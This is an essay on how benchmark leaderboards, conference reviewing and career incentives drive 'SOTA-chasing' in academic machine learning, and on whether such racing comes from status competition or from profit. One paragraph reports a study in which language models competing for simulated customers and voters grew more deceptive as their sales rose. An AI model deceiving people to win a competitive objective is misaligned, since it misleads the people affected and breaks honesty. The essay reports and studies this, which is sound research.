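# State-of-the-art chasing in academic machine learning as prestige-driven racing

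## How academic machine learning ranks methods, papers and researchers

Machine learning is the part of computer science concerned with programs that improve from examples instead of following rules a programmer spelled out. University researchers mostly decide which of two methods is better by scoring both on the same test. The best score reported on a test is called the "state of the art", or SOTA. A new top score helps a paper get into a leading conference, and papers there help researchers get jobs. Critics call it "SOTA-chasing" when the score becomes the whole point of a paper.

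Some writers outside the field worry about AI companies racing each other to build dangerous systems. They point to state-of-the-art chasing in universities as a sign that people will race without any profit motive.

### From first experiment to a bold number

In an invented example, a doctoral student has an idea for a new component in a program that names the bird species in a photograph. She downloads a public collection of 50,000 photographs, each labeled with the bird's species. Its makers have already split it into 40,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing.

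The program adjusts its internal numbers on the training photographs until it names most of them correctly. That alone means little, because a program can simply memorise. So she also tries it on the validation photographs, which it does not learn from, and uses those results to make choices: how large the network should be, how fast it should learn, when to stop. After forty versions she has picked the one that happens to suit these particular 5,000 photographs, so its validation score flatters it. She keeps the test photographs for the end. She runs the chosen version on them once and counts the mistakes. (Once in principle. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's chapter *Datasets* notes that popular test sets often see tens of thousands of evaluations.)

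Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write that count as an average:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here *f* is the program, *x* a photograph, *y* its true species, *n* the number of test photographs, and ℓ the penalty, here 1 for a wrong name and 0 for a right one. Her program makes 330 mistakes in 5,000, an error of 6.6% and an accuracy of 93.4%. She wants to use these figures to estimate how well the program would do on new photographs from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient to justify this: the test data are independent of the program, each example is drawn independently from the same source, and there are enough examples. Repeated use of the test set weakens the first condition, though they add that it does not always invalidate the inference.

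To interpret a new method's accuracy, readers need a baseline, an older or simpler method that the new one should beat. Suppose a researcher's method reaches 93.4%. She runs a standard network with its default settings and gets 91.2%, then copies the best result so far, 93.1%, from the literature. She puts her own result in the bottom row of the table, in bold.

Her method's result is in bold because of fifteen photographs. She also spent two months tuning her own method and an afternoon on the baseline, which the table doesn't show.

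The fixed task, dataset and scoring rule together make a benchmark, and a public ranking of methods by their score on it is a leaderboard. Some organisers keep the test answers secret. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, uses one secret set of data for the running leaderboard and a different one to decide the winner. The next group to propose a method for the bird task has to beat 93.4% or explain to reviewers why it did not. Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing a phrase from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, call this the "iron rule" of the field, meaning that a new algorithm is justified largely by outperforming the state of the art.

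### Where the shared tests came from

In the late 1950s, several American laboratories had methods for reading handwritten characters, but each had tested its method only on its own samples. At Bell Labs, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky collected the 26 capital letters and ten digits from 50 writers, put the 1,800 characters on punch cards, and used them to test other researchers' methods. Orr and Kang (2024) report in *AI as a Sport* that a method for which Bledsoe and Browning had claimed 78.4% accuracy achieved 19.6% on the new cards.

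Bledsoe asked for the data, and Highleyman posted him the cards. Bledsoe then trained on 40 of the writers, tested on the other ten, and got about 60% of the characters wrong. In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) say this may be the first train-test split. They also credit Highleyman with the first formal study of such splits. In *Dr. Bill's Doctoral Thesis*, Highleyman (2017) recalled fitting on half of his samples and testing on the other half. Munson, Duda and Hart (1968), in *Experiments with Highleyman's Data*, brought the error on the same data down to 32%, estimated how often people misread the characters, and proposed the human rate as the standard to aim for. The comparison with human performance is therefore nearly as old as the train-test split. Fewer than twenty copies of the data may ever have existed.

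Shared tests became common again in the 1980s, with government funding. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, had grown wary of a field that kept promising more than it delivered. In 1986 one of its managers, Charles Wayne, addressed this distrust with a scheme in which DARPA would define a task, and the government's standards institute, NIST, would prepare the data and score each laboratory's system on examples it had not seen. An early product was TIMIT, a speech dataset of 6,300 utterances by 630 speakers. Researchers disliked the scheme at first, and one compared it to being back in first grade. Kenneth Church, a computational linguist, later recalled that the people who had objected to two tests a year ended up testing themselves hourly. According to Orr and Kang, some laboratories joined without any DARPA funding, which suggests that the ranking itself attracted them,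 though they may also have hoped for a later grant.

Soon, creating a benchmark no longer required a sponsor. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began sharing a collection of datasets that anyone could download. The complaint about SOTA-chasing followed within a decade. In a passage that Hardt and Recht reprint, Aha recalled that Lorenza Saitta denounced the collection at a 1995 conference for letting researchers publish dull papers about small variations on existing algorithms.

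Netflix provided the next template for ranking methods in 2006, when it offered a million dollars to anyone who could improve its film recommendations by 10% and put a running leaderboard online. A team led by AT&T researchers won in 2009. Netflix never used the winning system, which combined 104 algorithms, because the extra accuracy didn't justify the work of deploying it.

The ImageNet contest showed machine learning researchers that a single benchmark result could redirect their field, and many then tried to produce the next such result. ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017, its organisers ran a yearly image recognition contest on a subset of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Programs could make five guesses per image, and an error meant that all five were wrong. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error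 rate as 28.2% in 2010 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human. In 2012, AlexNet, the only deep neural network in that year's contest, won with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten points lower than the runner-up's. By 2014, nearly every entry was a deep network, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019).

In language research, GLUE then combined several tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, into one benchmark of "general language understanding". Researchers introduced a harder successor, SuperGLUE, in 2019. MMLU later tested language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. Chief executives now quote their company's MMLU score to shareholders, as Hardt remarks in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. When Google introduced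 its Gemini models in 2023, it claimed the state of the art on 30 benchmarks.

### How a score becomes a career

Conference papers matter most in machine learning, whereas most sciences give more weight to journal articles. The leading conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which cover the whole field, and CVPR, which covers computer vision. The usual explanation is speed. A conference has a deadline and decides within months (ACL, the main conference for computational linguistics, took 92 days in 2021), while a journal can take a year, by which time a better method may well have appeared. Habit is another reason. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes how the AlexNet paper appeared at NeurIPS, and how Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR, another conference, in 2013 as a home for deep learning.

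In a typical review cycle, authors upload a paper without their names on it. The organisers, with considerable help from software, assign it to a few anonymous reviewers, many of whom have their own papers in the same round. The reviewers comment on the paper and score it, the authors reply, a more senior researcher weighs the exchange, and the programme chairs accept or reject the paper. If it is rejected, the authors usually revise it and send it to the next conference. ICLR's process is more public than most. Anyone can read the discussion, and even rejected papers end up online with their authors' names.

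ICLR's organisers, explaining their submission rules for 2027, say that reviewers judge correctness, which is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to verify, and significance, which is a matter of taste. A bold number in a table looks like evidence of both, and a tired reviewer can check it in ten seconds. Many reviewers are tired because the field now has many more newcomers than experts.

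The same organisers acknowledge that institutions use publication to decide who gets jobs, tenure (a permanent post), grant money and computing time, because the true impact of research often becomes clear only after years. They don't list PhD admission, but many applicants to the best-known programmes now already have a conference paper. Researchers whose papers are accepted can get the computing time to run larger experiments, which makes their next paper easier.

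### What the critics mean by SOTA-chasing

Kenneth Church, the linguist who recalled the hourly tests, and Valia Kordoni defined SOTA-chasing in 2022 as papers that "report SOTA numbers, but contribute little of lasting value to the literature". This definition excludes papers such as AlexNet, which had a top score but also made a lasting contribution. The student's bird paper might fit it if the fifteen photographs turn out to be its only contribution.

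Church and Kordoni name two root causes of state-of-the-art chasing. The first is a lack of leadership. A few influential people in universities, companies and government used to set the research agenda with long-term goals in mind. Now, Church and Kordoni argue, it emerges from below, from websites that list benchmarks and popular models, and students who need a paper accepted at the next conference pick whatever looks likely to succeed there. The second cause is poor reviewing, which they trace to conferences using software that assigns papers to reviewers who do not know the topic. Authors therefore need an argument that persuades non-experts, and beating the previous best result does. They cite a blog post by Anna Rogers that opens with a real three-line review, whose main objection to a paper was that its results "do not beat the state of the art models".

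Church and Kordoni base their diagnosis on long experience of one field, computational linguistics, rather than on measurement. Saitta's complaint also conflicts with part of it, because dull incremental papers were already there in 1995, when machine learning was small and no conference used software to assign thousands of papers to reviewers. Bad matching may make the problem worse, but it can hardly have started it. Koch and Peterson, whom *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes, emphasise the reward. If only top accuracy earns a high-status publication, they argue, the safest choice is to make a small improvement to a proven method. That would be true even with excellent reviewers, provided they also favoured top accuracy. *Position* (2026), which argues for putting ideas at the centre of the field, complains that researchers still often judge work by its benchmark numbers.

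### When competition becomes a race

So far this is only competition. Suppose two groups both want the top score on the bird photographs, and both tune the baseline properly and repeat their runs before publishing. One group loses, but readers get two sound results. The competition becomes a race when a group skips the repeats only because it expects the other group to skip them. A cut corner is a sign of racing if the group would have taken more care had it been able to trust its rivals to do the same. A group with no rivals might cut the same corner out of carelessness.

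The rules of a contest can make racing more or less tempting. TREC, a series of text-search workshops that DARPA and NIST started in 1992, uses shared data and common scoring like other benchmarks, but participants must sign a form agreeing not to advertise their results. Church and Kordoni admire this rule but report that people still find it hard to resist boasting.

The difference matters because of a larger dispute about why AI companies might race towards dangerous systems. One side blames coordination failure, which some writers on AI risk call "Moloch". Every developer might prefer a slower and more careful contest, but none gains by slowing down alone, so none does. On this account, profit is only one of the prizes that can cause a race, and state laboratories or charities could end up in one just as easily. The other side blames capitalism, arguing that a market in AI produces a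 race because investors want growth and a firm that holds back loses its funding.

The remedies differ. If the trouble is coordination, then taking the laboratories out of the market leaves the race running, and what is missing is an agreement that rivals can enforce on each other. If the trouble is capitalism, then changing who owns the laboratories, or what pays, removes much of the pressure. (It is possible to believe a bit of both, and then the argument is about proportions.)

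Academic machine learning can test whether capitalism explains racing, since its prizes are acceptance, rank and credit for being first. People who blame capitalism can answer that corporate interests affect this field too, since Netflix put up the million dollars and the scores that researchers taught each other to respect now appear in shareholder presentations. Orr and Kang also see influence in the other direction, and argue that the competitive culture of benchmarking lends force to what people now call the "AI race" between companies such as Google and Microsoft. Universities count as evidence against the capitalist explanation only if researchers are racing, not merely competing, and doing it for reasons that would survive if the companies' money went away.

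## The view that status competition alone produces a race

Many writers on AI risk got the word "Moloch" from Scott Alexander's blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander took the name from an Allen Ginsberg poem and used it for arrangements that everyone hates but keeps going. He imagines a country where all citizens must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who refuses, complains or fails to enforce the rules. Everyone would like to stop, but the shocks continue without a tyrant ordering them because whoever stops first dies.

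Alexander notes that many readers of the poem think Moloch stands for capitalism. He agrees that capitalism is a big part of it, but thinks the fit is imperfect. (Nobody in the electric-shock country makes any money.)

*Moloch*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, gives an example from science. Scientists spend more and more time on grant applications because their colleagues do. Together they win no more grant money than before, so the extra time is wasted. If they all promised to cap their hours, each would do better by breaking the promise. The scientists in this example are competing for money, but they would face the same problem if they were competing for medals.

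### Why nobody simply fixes science

Alexander's essay includes science among its cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, explains the mechanism at length in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). Scientists give nearly all the credit for a finding to whoever reports it first and very little to whoever checks it. The most prestigious journals therefore don't publish mere replications. Hiring committees look for papers in those journals, so researchers run many small studies, each just big enough to pass the usual statistical test.

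Each party has a reason not to change first. An editor who demanded replications would lose the most exciting papers to another journal. A committee that gave equal weight to lesser journals would hire less prestigious people. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing their behavior alone. Yudkowsky complains that a better equilibrium exists and science has no way to reach it.

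In Yudkowsky's account, profit became a factor only after some journals had become prestigious, when Elsevier and other publishers bought them and raised the price of access. Scientists get none of this money, even for editing and reviewing. In a few cases a whole editorial board has resigned and started a new journal, and the field has followed. So scientists can sometimes coordinate, though Yudkowsky thinks it is hard even against an opponent as unpopular as Elsevier, and harder when the aim is better statistics.

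In his review of the book on Slate Star Codex (*Book Review*, 2017), Alexander calls it a work of theodicy, the branch of theology that asks why a good God permits evil, with the invisible hand of the market in place of God. He also raises the obvious objection that if science were broken, anyone with a little money could set up a better version, collect the Nobel Prizes and wait for everyone else to switch. Dozens of governments, universities and private institutions could have tried this, and he observes that none has. He doesn't conclude that science is fine, because the same reasoning would prove that nothing can be bad anywhere.

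Yudkowsky answers that a reformer needs good people, and good people go where other good people are. A new institution therefore attracts those who failed at the old ones, and soon gets a poor reputation. This isn't always true, since machine learning researchers founded a new conference, ICLR, that became prestigious. But authors now compete for places at ICLR much as they do at other conferences.

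### Older versions of the idea

In a 1957 paper on disputes over who made a discovery first, such as the one between Newton and Leibniz over calculus, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists are expected to be original and are rewarded mainly with the recognition of their peers. He did not think vanity was enough to explain the disputes, because modest scientists got into them too, and bystanders with nothing to gain joined in. He thought outright fraud was rare and smaller lapses more common. Newton had no investors, so his case is good evidence that people will fight bitterly over credit alone, but it is weaker evidence that they will do worse work for it.

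The comparison to an arms race comes from the economist Robert Frank. If two rival countries both buy more bombs, both are poorer and neither is safer, but neither can stop because being the less well-armed country is worse still. Frank calls this a positional arms race, and he has applied the idea to universities that bid against each other for whatever raises their rank. His examples usually involve money because he writes about winner-take-all markets, but his argument requires only that people care about their place relative to others.

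### Two labs

Suppose the two labs competing on the bird photographs can each either be careful or rush. The lab that publishes first earns *F* in recognition and the other earns *S*. If both make the same choice, they tie and each gets half of *F* + *S*. Rushing lowers a lab's result by *c*, for lost sleep and perhaps later embarrassment. With *F* = 10, *S* = 4 and *c* = 1, a lab's result depends on its rival's choice as follows.

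| | The rival is careful | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The lab is careful | (*F* + *S*)/2 = 7 | *S* = 4 |
| The lab rushes | *F* − *c* = 9 | (*F* + *S*)/2 − *c* = 6 |

Against a careful rival, rushing pays if *F* − *c* is more than (*F* + *S*)/2. Against a rushing rival, it pays if (*F* + *S*)/2 − *c* is more than *S*. Both conditions simplify to the same thing:

$$\frac{F - S}{2} > c$$

Here 3 is more than 1, so each lab does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both rush and get 6 each, when they would have got 7 each if both had taken care. The table leaves out their readers, who get two unreliable papers.

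None of these variables represents money. The labs rush because coming first is worth so much more than coming second. Both would be careful if the lab that came second received 9 instead of 4, or if reviewers caught enough rushed work to push *c* above 3.

*Academic publishing*, a post on the research policy blog Leiden Madtrics, has a similar table, in which two researchers each choose between writing a few good papers and many poor ones. Each scores 3 if both choose quality and 2 if both choose quantity. If they differ, the one who chose quantity scores 4 and the other scores 1. Nobody measured these scores or the 10 and the 4 above. Tables like these can prove that status could be enough to cause a race, but not that it is enough in any real field.

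The result also depends on having few labs. Suppose a hundred labs want the same first place and everyone else gets 4 points. Once six labs are rushing, a seventh would lose by joining, because a one-in-seven chance at the extra 6 points is worth less than the 1 point it loses by rushing. In a large field, then, most labs would not join a race for a single prize. Conference acceptance is different because there are thousands of places to win.

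### What if the labs meet again?

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply to Alexander, finds most of his examples too gloomy. Nintil argues that in the electric-shock country, someone would tell their family that the rules were mad, the family would agree, word would spread to friends, and the system would soon collapse. Real dilemmas also tend to repeat, and people who expect to meet again often learn to cooperate. Nintil adds that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that even 95% selfishness would give a better result.

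The objection about repetition can be tried on the two labs. Suppose they agree to be careful, and each warns that if the other ever rushes, it will rush in every later contest. A lab that keeps its word gets 7 each time. If it cheats, it gets 9 once and 6 from then on. Let δ be the value a lab puts on the next contest relative to the present one, so that it counts the contest after that at δ², and so on. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

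$$\frac{7}{1-\delta} \ge 9 + \frac{6\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which holds when δ is at least 2/3.

A professor with twenty years left in their career might well value the next contest that highly, but a student who needs a job by the summer may not. Each lab must also be able to tell that the other rushed, which is hard from a results table. Nintil's objection is therefore strongest in small, settled fields where people check each other's work, and weaker in machine learning, which is large and full of newcomers.

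Employers could also change what they reward without waiting for anyone else. In a comment under the Leiden Madtrics post, David Colquhoun suggests asking job applicants for their best two to four papers, ignoring the rest, and questioning the applicants closely about their methods. A department that did this would reduce its reward for publishing many papers, but its students would still have to find jobs at places that count papers.

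### How weak methods spread without anyone choosing them

The two labs rush on purpose. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories to test whether standards could fall even if every researcher were honest and nobody acted strategically.

Each lab has a *power*, *W*, which is its chance of confirming a hypothesis that is in fact true. Each also puts in some amount of *effort*, from 1 to 100, to avoid confirming false ones. Effort takes time. In each round a lab starts a new study with probability

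$$h = 1 - 0.2\,\log_{10}(\text{effort})$$

so a lab with an effort of 75 starts one about 63% of the time, and a lab with an effort of 1 always does. The chance that a lab confirms a false hypothesis is

$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1 - W)\times\text{effort}}$$

With a power of 0.8, this comes to 5% for the careful lab and 67% for the careless one.

One new hypothesis in ten is true, and labs can publish a new finding only if it is positive. Given these figures, the careful lab publishes about 0.08 papers per round, 36% of them false. The careless lab publishes 0.68 papers per round, nearly nine times as many, and 88% of them are false.

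After each round, the program picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten, and the one with the most accumulated reward founds a new lab, which copies its parent's methods with occasional small changes. Labs earn rewards by publishing, and Smaldino and McElreath say these rewards can stand for prestige, influence or funding.

Smaldino and McElreath held statistical power fixed in their simulation, let labs' effort vary, and ran it for a million rounds. Effort fell and false discoveries increased, even though no lab cheated. They compare the process to the evolution of giraffes, whose necks grew longer because long-necked giraffes had more offspring, not because any giraffe stretched its neck.

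They also tried to stop the decline in effort. A lab whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what the original paper had earned, and in some runs half of all studies were replications. Effort declined more slowly but still fell to its minimum. Their explanation is that as long as some papers go unchecked, a few careless labs will escape the penalty, and those labs will be the most successful of all.

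In a 2023 correction, Smaldino and McElreath report that a coding error in the model for *The natural selection of bad science* made labs always use the initial replication rate instead of their own. The error spoils the runs in which labs could evolve a different rate, but should not matter where the rate was fixed, as in the runs with 50% replications. They say their conclusions stand. Another team had rebuilt the model for *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* and brought in the original authors only later, to discuss the results.

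Other modellers reach similar conclusions. According to *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection*, the decline needs only a bottleneck in hiring or promotion and a measure of success that sloppy work can inflate. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* describes a model by Higginson and Munafò in which researchers best advance their careers by chasing new findings with small studies that have only a 10% to 40% chance of detecting a real effect.

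For evidence from outside the simulation, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 1960 and 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect. This hadn't improved in five decades, although statisticians had complained about it since 1962. The pattern fits the model, but it would also fit researchers deliberately reducing their sample sizes, and Smaldino and McElreath suspect that both happen.

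The labs in this simulation aren't strictly racing, because they never look at their rivals, and this affects the remedy. A pact might help the two labs with the bird photographs, but it wouldn't help researchers who learned bad habits from a successful supervisor and believe they are being careful. To change those habits, universities would have to change what they reward.

### A race to build AI in which the prize isn't money

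*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race that most worries writers on AI risk, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

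A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *d*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

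$$\frac{s\,e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{n\,e}$$

If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of a disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. But if the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, they take no risks.

The danger in this model therefore comes from how much each team minds losing to the others. Two charities whose founders can't stand each other could have an enmity near 1, while two companies with the same shareholders might have very little. Armstrong and colleagues once call a successful project "profitable", but their equations don't depend on profit, and they say the model can apply to similar competitions. In a real company, though, profit may be the reason the enmity is high.

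"Racing to the Precipice" finds, surprisingly, that disaster is more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. A leaderboard gives researchers some of this information, though only about methods their rivals have already made public.

### What the view needs from universities

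The best-known versions of this argument are about science in general or about teams building AI. Yudkowsky's main example is medical research, and Smaldino and McElreath's data come from the behavioural sciences. Koch and Peterson come close to making the argument for machine learning with their point about safe, small improvements, but a researcher could choose such improvements without having any rivals.

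A 2025 machine learning paper by Batu El and James Zou, discussed in the linguistics blog Language Log's post *"Moloch's bargain"?*, also cites Alexander's essay on Moloch. El and Zou trained language models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users, and found that a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. But the competitors in their study are language models, and they blame market pressure.

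People who hold the coordination-failure view want academic machine learning to serve as a counterexample to the claim that AI companies race only because of capitalism. A single field where people race for rank alone is enough to refute the "only". The example has to come from a real field, because people who build theoretical models of races choose the prizes themselves. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, for instance, looked for rushed work among biologists competing to publish protein structures first.

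The view allows that profit can make a race worse. In the two-lab table, a company that offered the winner a large salary would raise *F* and make a barely worthwhile race far more attractive. On this view, the labs would have rushed even without the company.

People who hold this view often make the stronger claim that AI companies would race much as they do now even if they were taken out of the market. One example from universities can't establish that. Establishing it would also require knowing how large the gap between first and second place would be without the money, and whether a prize like a conference paper is similar enough to a powerful AI system for the comparison to hold.

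## The view that universities already run on profit

People who blame capitalism answer that machine learning is a poor counterexample. Researchers can make money from a high rank fairly quickly, and people with money chose many of the tests they compete on.

Suppose the student with the bird photographs gets her paper accepted. Nobody pays her for it, but it gets her an internship at a technology company, which leads to a job offer, and she uses the company's computers for her next paper. If she hadn't expected any of this, she might have spent longer tuning the baseline. On this view, money is part of why people compete for a higher score, though someone who watched only the leaderboard would conclude otherwise.

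### How a body without owners comes to act like a firm

"Academic capitalism" is the thesis that universities and their staff compete for money like firms in a market. A public university has no shareholders to receive a surplus, but it still has to pay wages, and it competes for much of its income.

Research grants are the clearest example. Agencies receive more good proposals than they can fund, so they pick the ones that look strongest. The winning professor can hire students and buy computing time, and the university usually keeps part of the grant for its buildings and administrators. A department that needs this income prefers to hire people who win grants, and the panels that award grants look at publications. University rankings add to the pressure, because research output counts towards a university's rank, and fee-paying students use the rankings when they apply. Some governments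 also grade departments. In Britain, panels of academics assess research every few years, and funding bodies distribute money partly according to the grades.

In this chain, the university seeks income, the head of department wants a good grade, the professor wants to keep paying his students, and the student learns that she needs a paper at NeurIPS. They can all act on these motives without having to care about birds or profit.

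The thesis is hard to use against the Moloch story, because if grants and rankings can create market-like pressure inside institutions that nobody owns, then taking AI companies away from their owners might not remove the pressure either. A defender can reply that governments chose these contests and could fund research differently, as they once did. In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language researchers remembered "patient money" from DARPA, which required no deliverables or even a statement of work.

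### The funder who wanted a number

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, explain how AI research lost funding that did not demand quick results. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, searched archives, and tracked methods across 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues.

In their account, DARPA began in the 1960s to give a few groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon millions of dollars a year, and asked for little in return. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the recipients, recalled that grant holders would meet for a few days and help DARPA plan its next projects. According to a history DARPA itself commissioned, its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they watched how nervous the speakers looked. In the late 1980s the market for expert systems, programs built from hand-written if-then rules, collapsed,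 and the easy grants disappeared.

Koch and Peterson trace Charles Wayne's scheme of shared tests to his DARPA colleague Allen Sears. In 1985 Sears had a small budget for speech recognition and wanted to measure the return on it immediately. He proposed giving the grant to the most accurate laboratory and requiring everyone to share their methods. Wayne ran the first contest in 1987 with two entrants. A statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon. The next year, BBN's system won decisively against a larger field.

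Koch and Peterson argue that the contests changed who controlled the field. DARPA chose the problems, divided them into measurable tasks, invited companies to compete alongside universities, and offered cash where researchers had previously worked for publications, awards and citations. Researchers accepted this because money was scarce. Companies later began sponsoring their own contests, and a state-of-the-art result became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the main venues. On this account, the bolded result in a student's paper comes from a practice that began as a way to show a customer what its money had bought.

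After 2012, larger networks needed more data and more computers, and the power to set the agenda moved to companies such as Google and Facebook. Koch and Peterson quote Kenneth Church, who once ran language research at the Chinese company Baidu, as saying that "NIST no longer matters". They argue that universities have become a training pipeline for industry and depend on it for grants, data and pretrained models.

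Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2024) make the angriest version of this argument in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*. A product sells more easily if it is measurably better than the competition, and better performance currently requires bigger models and bigger budgets. Because scientists also count performance as progress, the companies with the most money automatically become the leading scientists. Academics who keep chasing the same numbers are then helping to advertise those companies' products.

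Freiesleben and Zezulka agree that DARPA had the authority and resources to make shared tests the norm. But researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* disagreed about why benchmarks took over language research in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Some pointed to an influx of methods from statistics and machine learning, while others thought the field had grown too big for people to follow its progress through their acquaintances. Neither explanation requires a funder who wants a return. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, emphasises a loop in which benchmarks reward accuracy, large networks achieve it, and the networks are so opaque that researchers struggle to judge them by anything else.

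DARPA, which started the contests, is a military research agency with no owners and no dividends, and this is a bigger problem for the view that profit is to blame. A planned economy with a budget for speech recognition could have held the same contest. DARPA's role is good evidence that funders shape what academics compete over, but the evidence about profit starts later, when companies with products to sell took over the funding.

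The contests also made exaggeration harder. Koch and Peterson say earlier researchers hyped their work because nobody measured their progress. A funder who wants value for money may sometimes make researchers more careful.

### How much company money reaches universities

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) checked whether 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies. They also looked for any financial tie, including a doctoral fellowship, an internship or a consultancy.

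| | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes, as a share of known cases | Yes, as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant or award, all professors | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| Grant or award, professors working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% |
| Any financial tie, all professors | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47% |

The higher percentages exclude over 40% of the professors, because their websites didn't give enough information. The last column counts all of these professors as having no tie, so it gives a minimum, which is still large. But a single internship fifteen years ago counts as much as a laboratory that a company pays for today, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn that four elite departments can't represent all universities. They worry that people who need grants will drift towards questions that the funder likes, but they don't accuse the professors of dishonesty.

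In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined the 100 most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The share with a company-affiliated author rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. If funding counts too, 79% of the later papers had a corporate tie, almost as many as the 81% with a university tie.

They also read the papers closely to see what the authors presented as valuable. Performance came up in 96% of them, while 68% didn't mention any need outside the field. It is tempting to put this down to the companies. But if only four papers in a hundred fail to praise performance, most of the older ones must have praised it too, at a time when companies had far less of a presence. (Koch and Peterson could answer that DARPA had already taught the field to care about it.)

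Looking only at the most cited papers also overstates how much companies are involved in ordinary research. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) found that industry papers receive significantly more citations than academic ones, and *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a similar advantage for papers funded by large technology companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson counted all papers at leading AI conferences for a 2023 article in *Science*, which MIT Sloan summarised. In 2020, 38% had an industry co-author, up from 22% in 2000, so most papers still had none.

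Companies also help pay for the conferences. Abdalla and Abdalla found that at least two of their 14 companies had sponsored NeurIPS at the highest level every year since 2015, and more than five in the most recent years they checked. For ACL, the computational linguistics conference, Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis estimate that Meta provided 8.1% of sponsorship from 2014 to 2023, Google 7.7% and Amazon 7.2%. These percentages are rough because the treasurer did not answer their request for the actual sums. They instead gave each year's top tier of sponsors a weight of 1 and halved the weight for each tier below.

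People who disagree about benchmarks often agree that industry influences what academics work on. Moritz Hardt, who defends benchmarks, writes for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that he is drawn to the claim that benchmarks serve industry's objectives. *Position* objects that academic incentives "unconsciously" copy the priorities of large industrial labs.

But these figures don't measure how careful researchers were. A company could persuade a whole department to study language models without causing any researcher to skip a repeat run. To show that profit causes racing, a study would have to compare the quality of papers with and without company ties, and these studies didn't.

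### Where the doctorates go

Company jobs can attract students even when no company funds their research. According to Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2004. By 2020, almost 70% did. Companies were also hiring AI professors away from universities at eight times the 2006 rate. For most students, then, a conference paper ends up as part of an application to a company, even if they didn't start writing it for that purpose.

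The 70% rate of departure to industry was still slightly below the average for engineering, so a high departure rate can't by itself explain anything special about machine learning.

Which researchers leave for industry matters more. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* used OpenAlex, a database of publications, and found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions are the most likely to leave. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* cites another study, in which 25% of AI researchers at the top five institutions in the Nature Index, a ranking by research output, moved to industry. This is what one would expect if companies were buying academic status.

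The same pattern would appear if companies were hiring for ability and the citations were a by-product. The two possibilities give the student different reasons to rush. If recruiters only count papers, a top score she got by neglecting the baseline helps her as much as an honest one, but it may help her very little if they question her for a day about her methods. A better test would take papers that reviewers could barely separate, some just accepted and some just rejected, and check whether the authors whose papers were accepted got better jobs.

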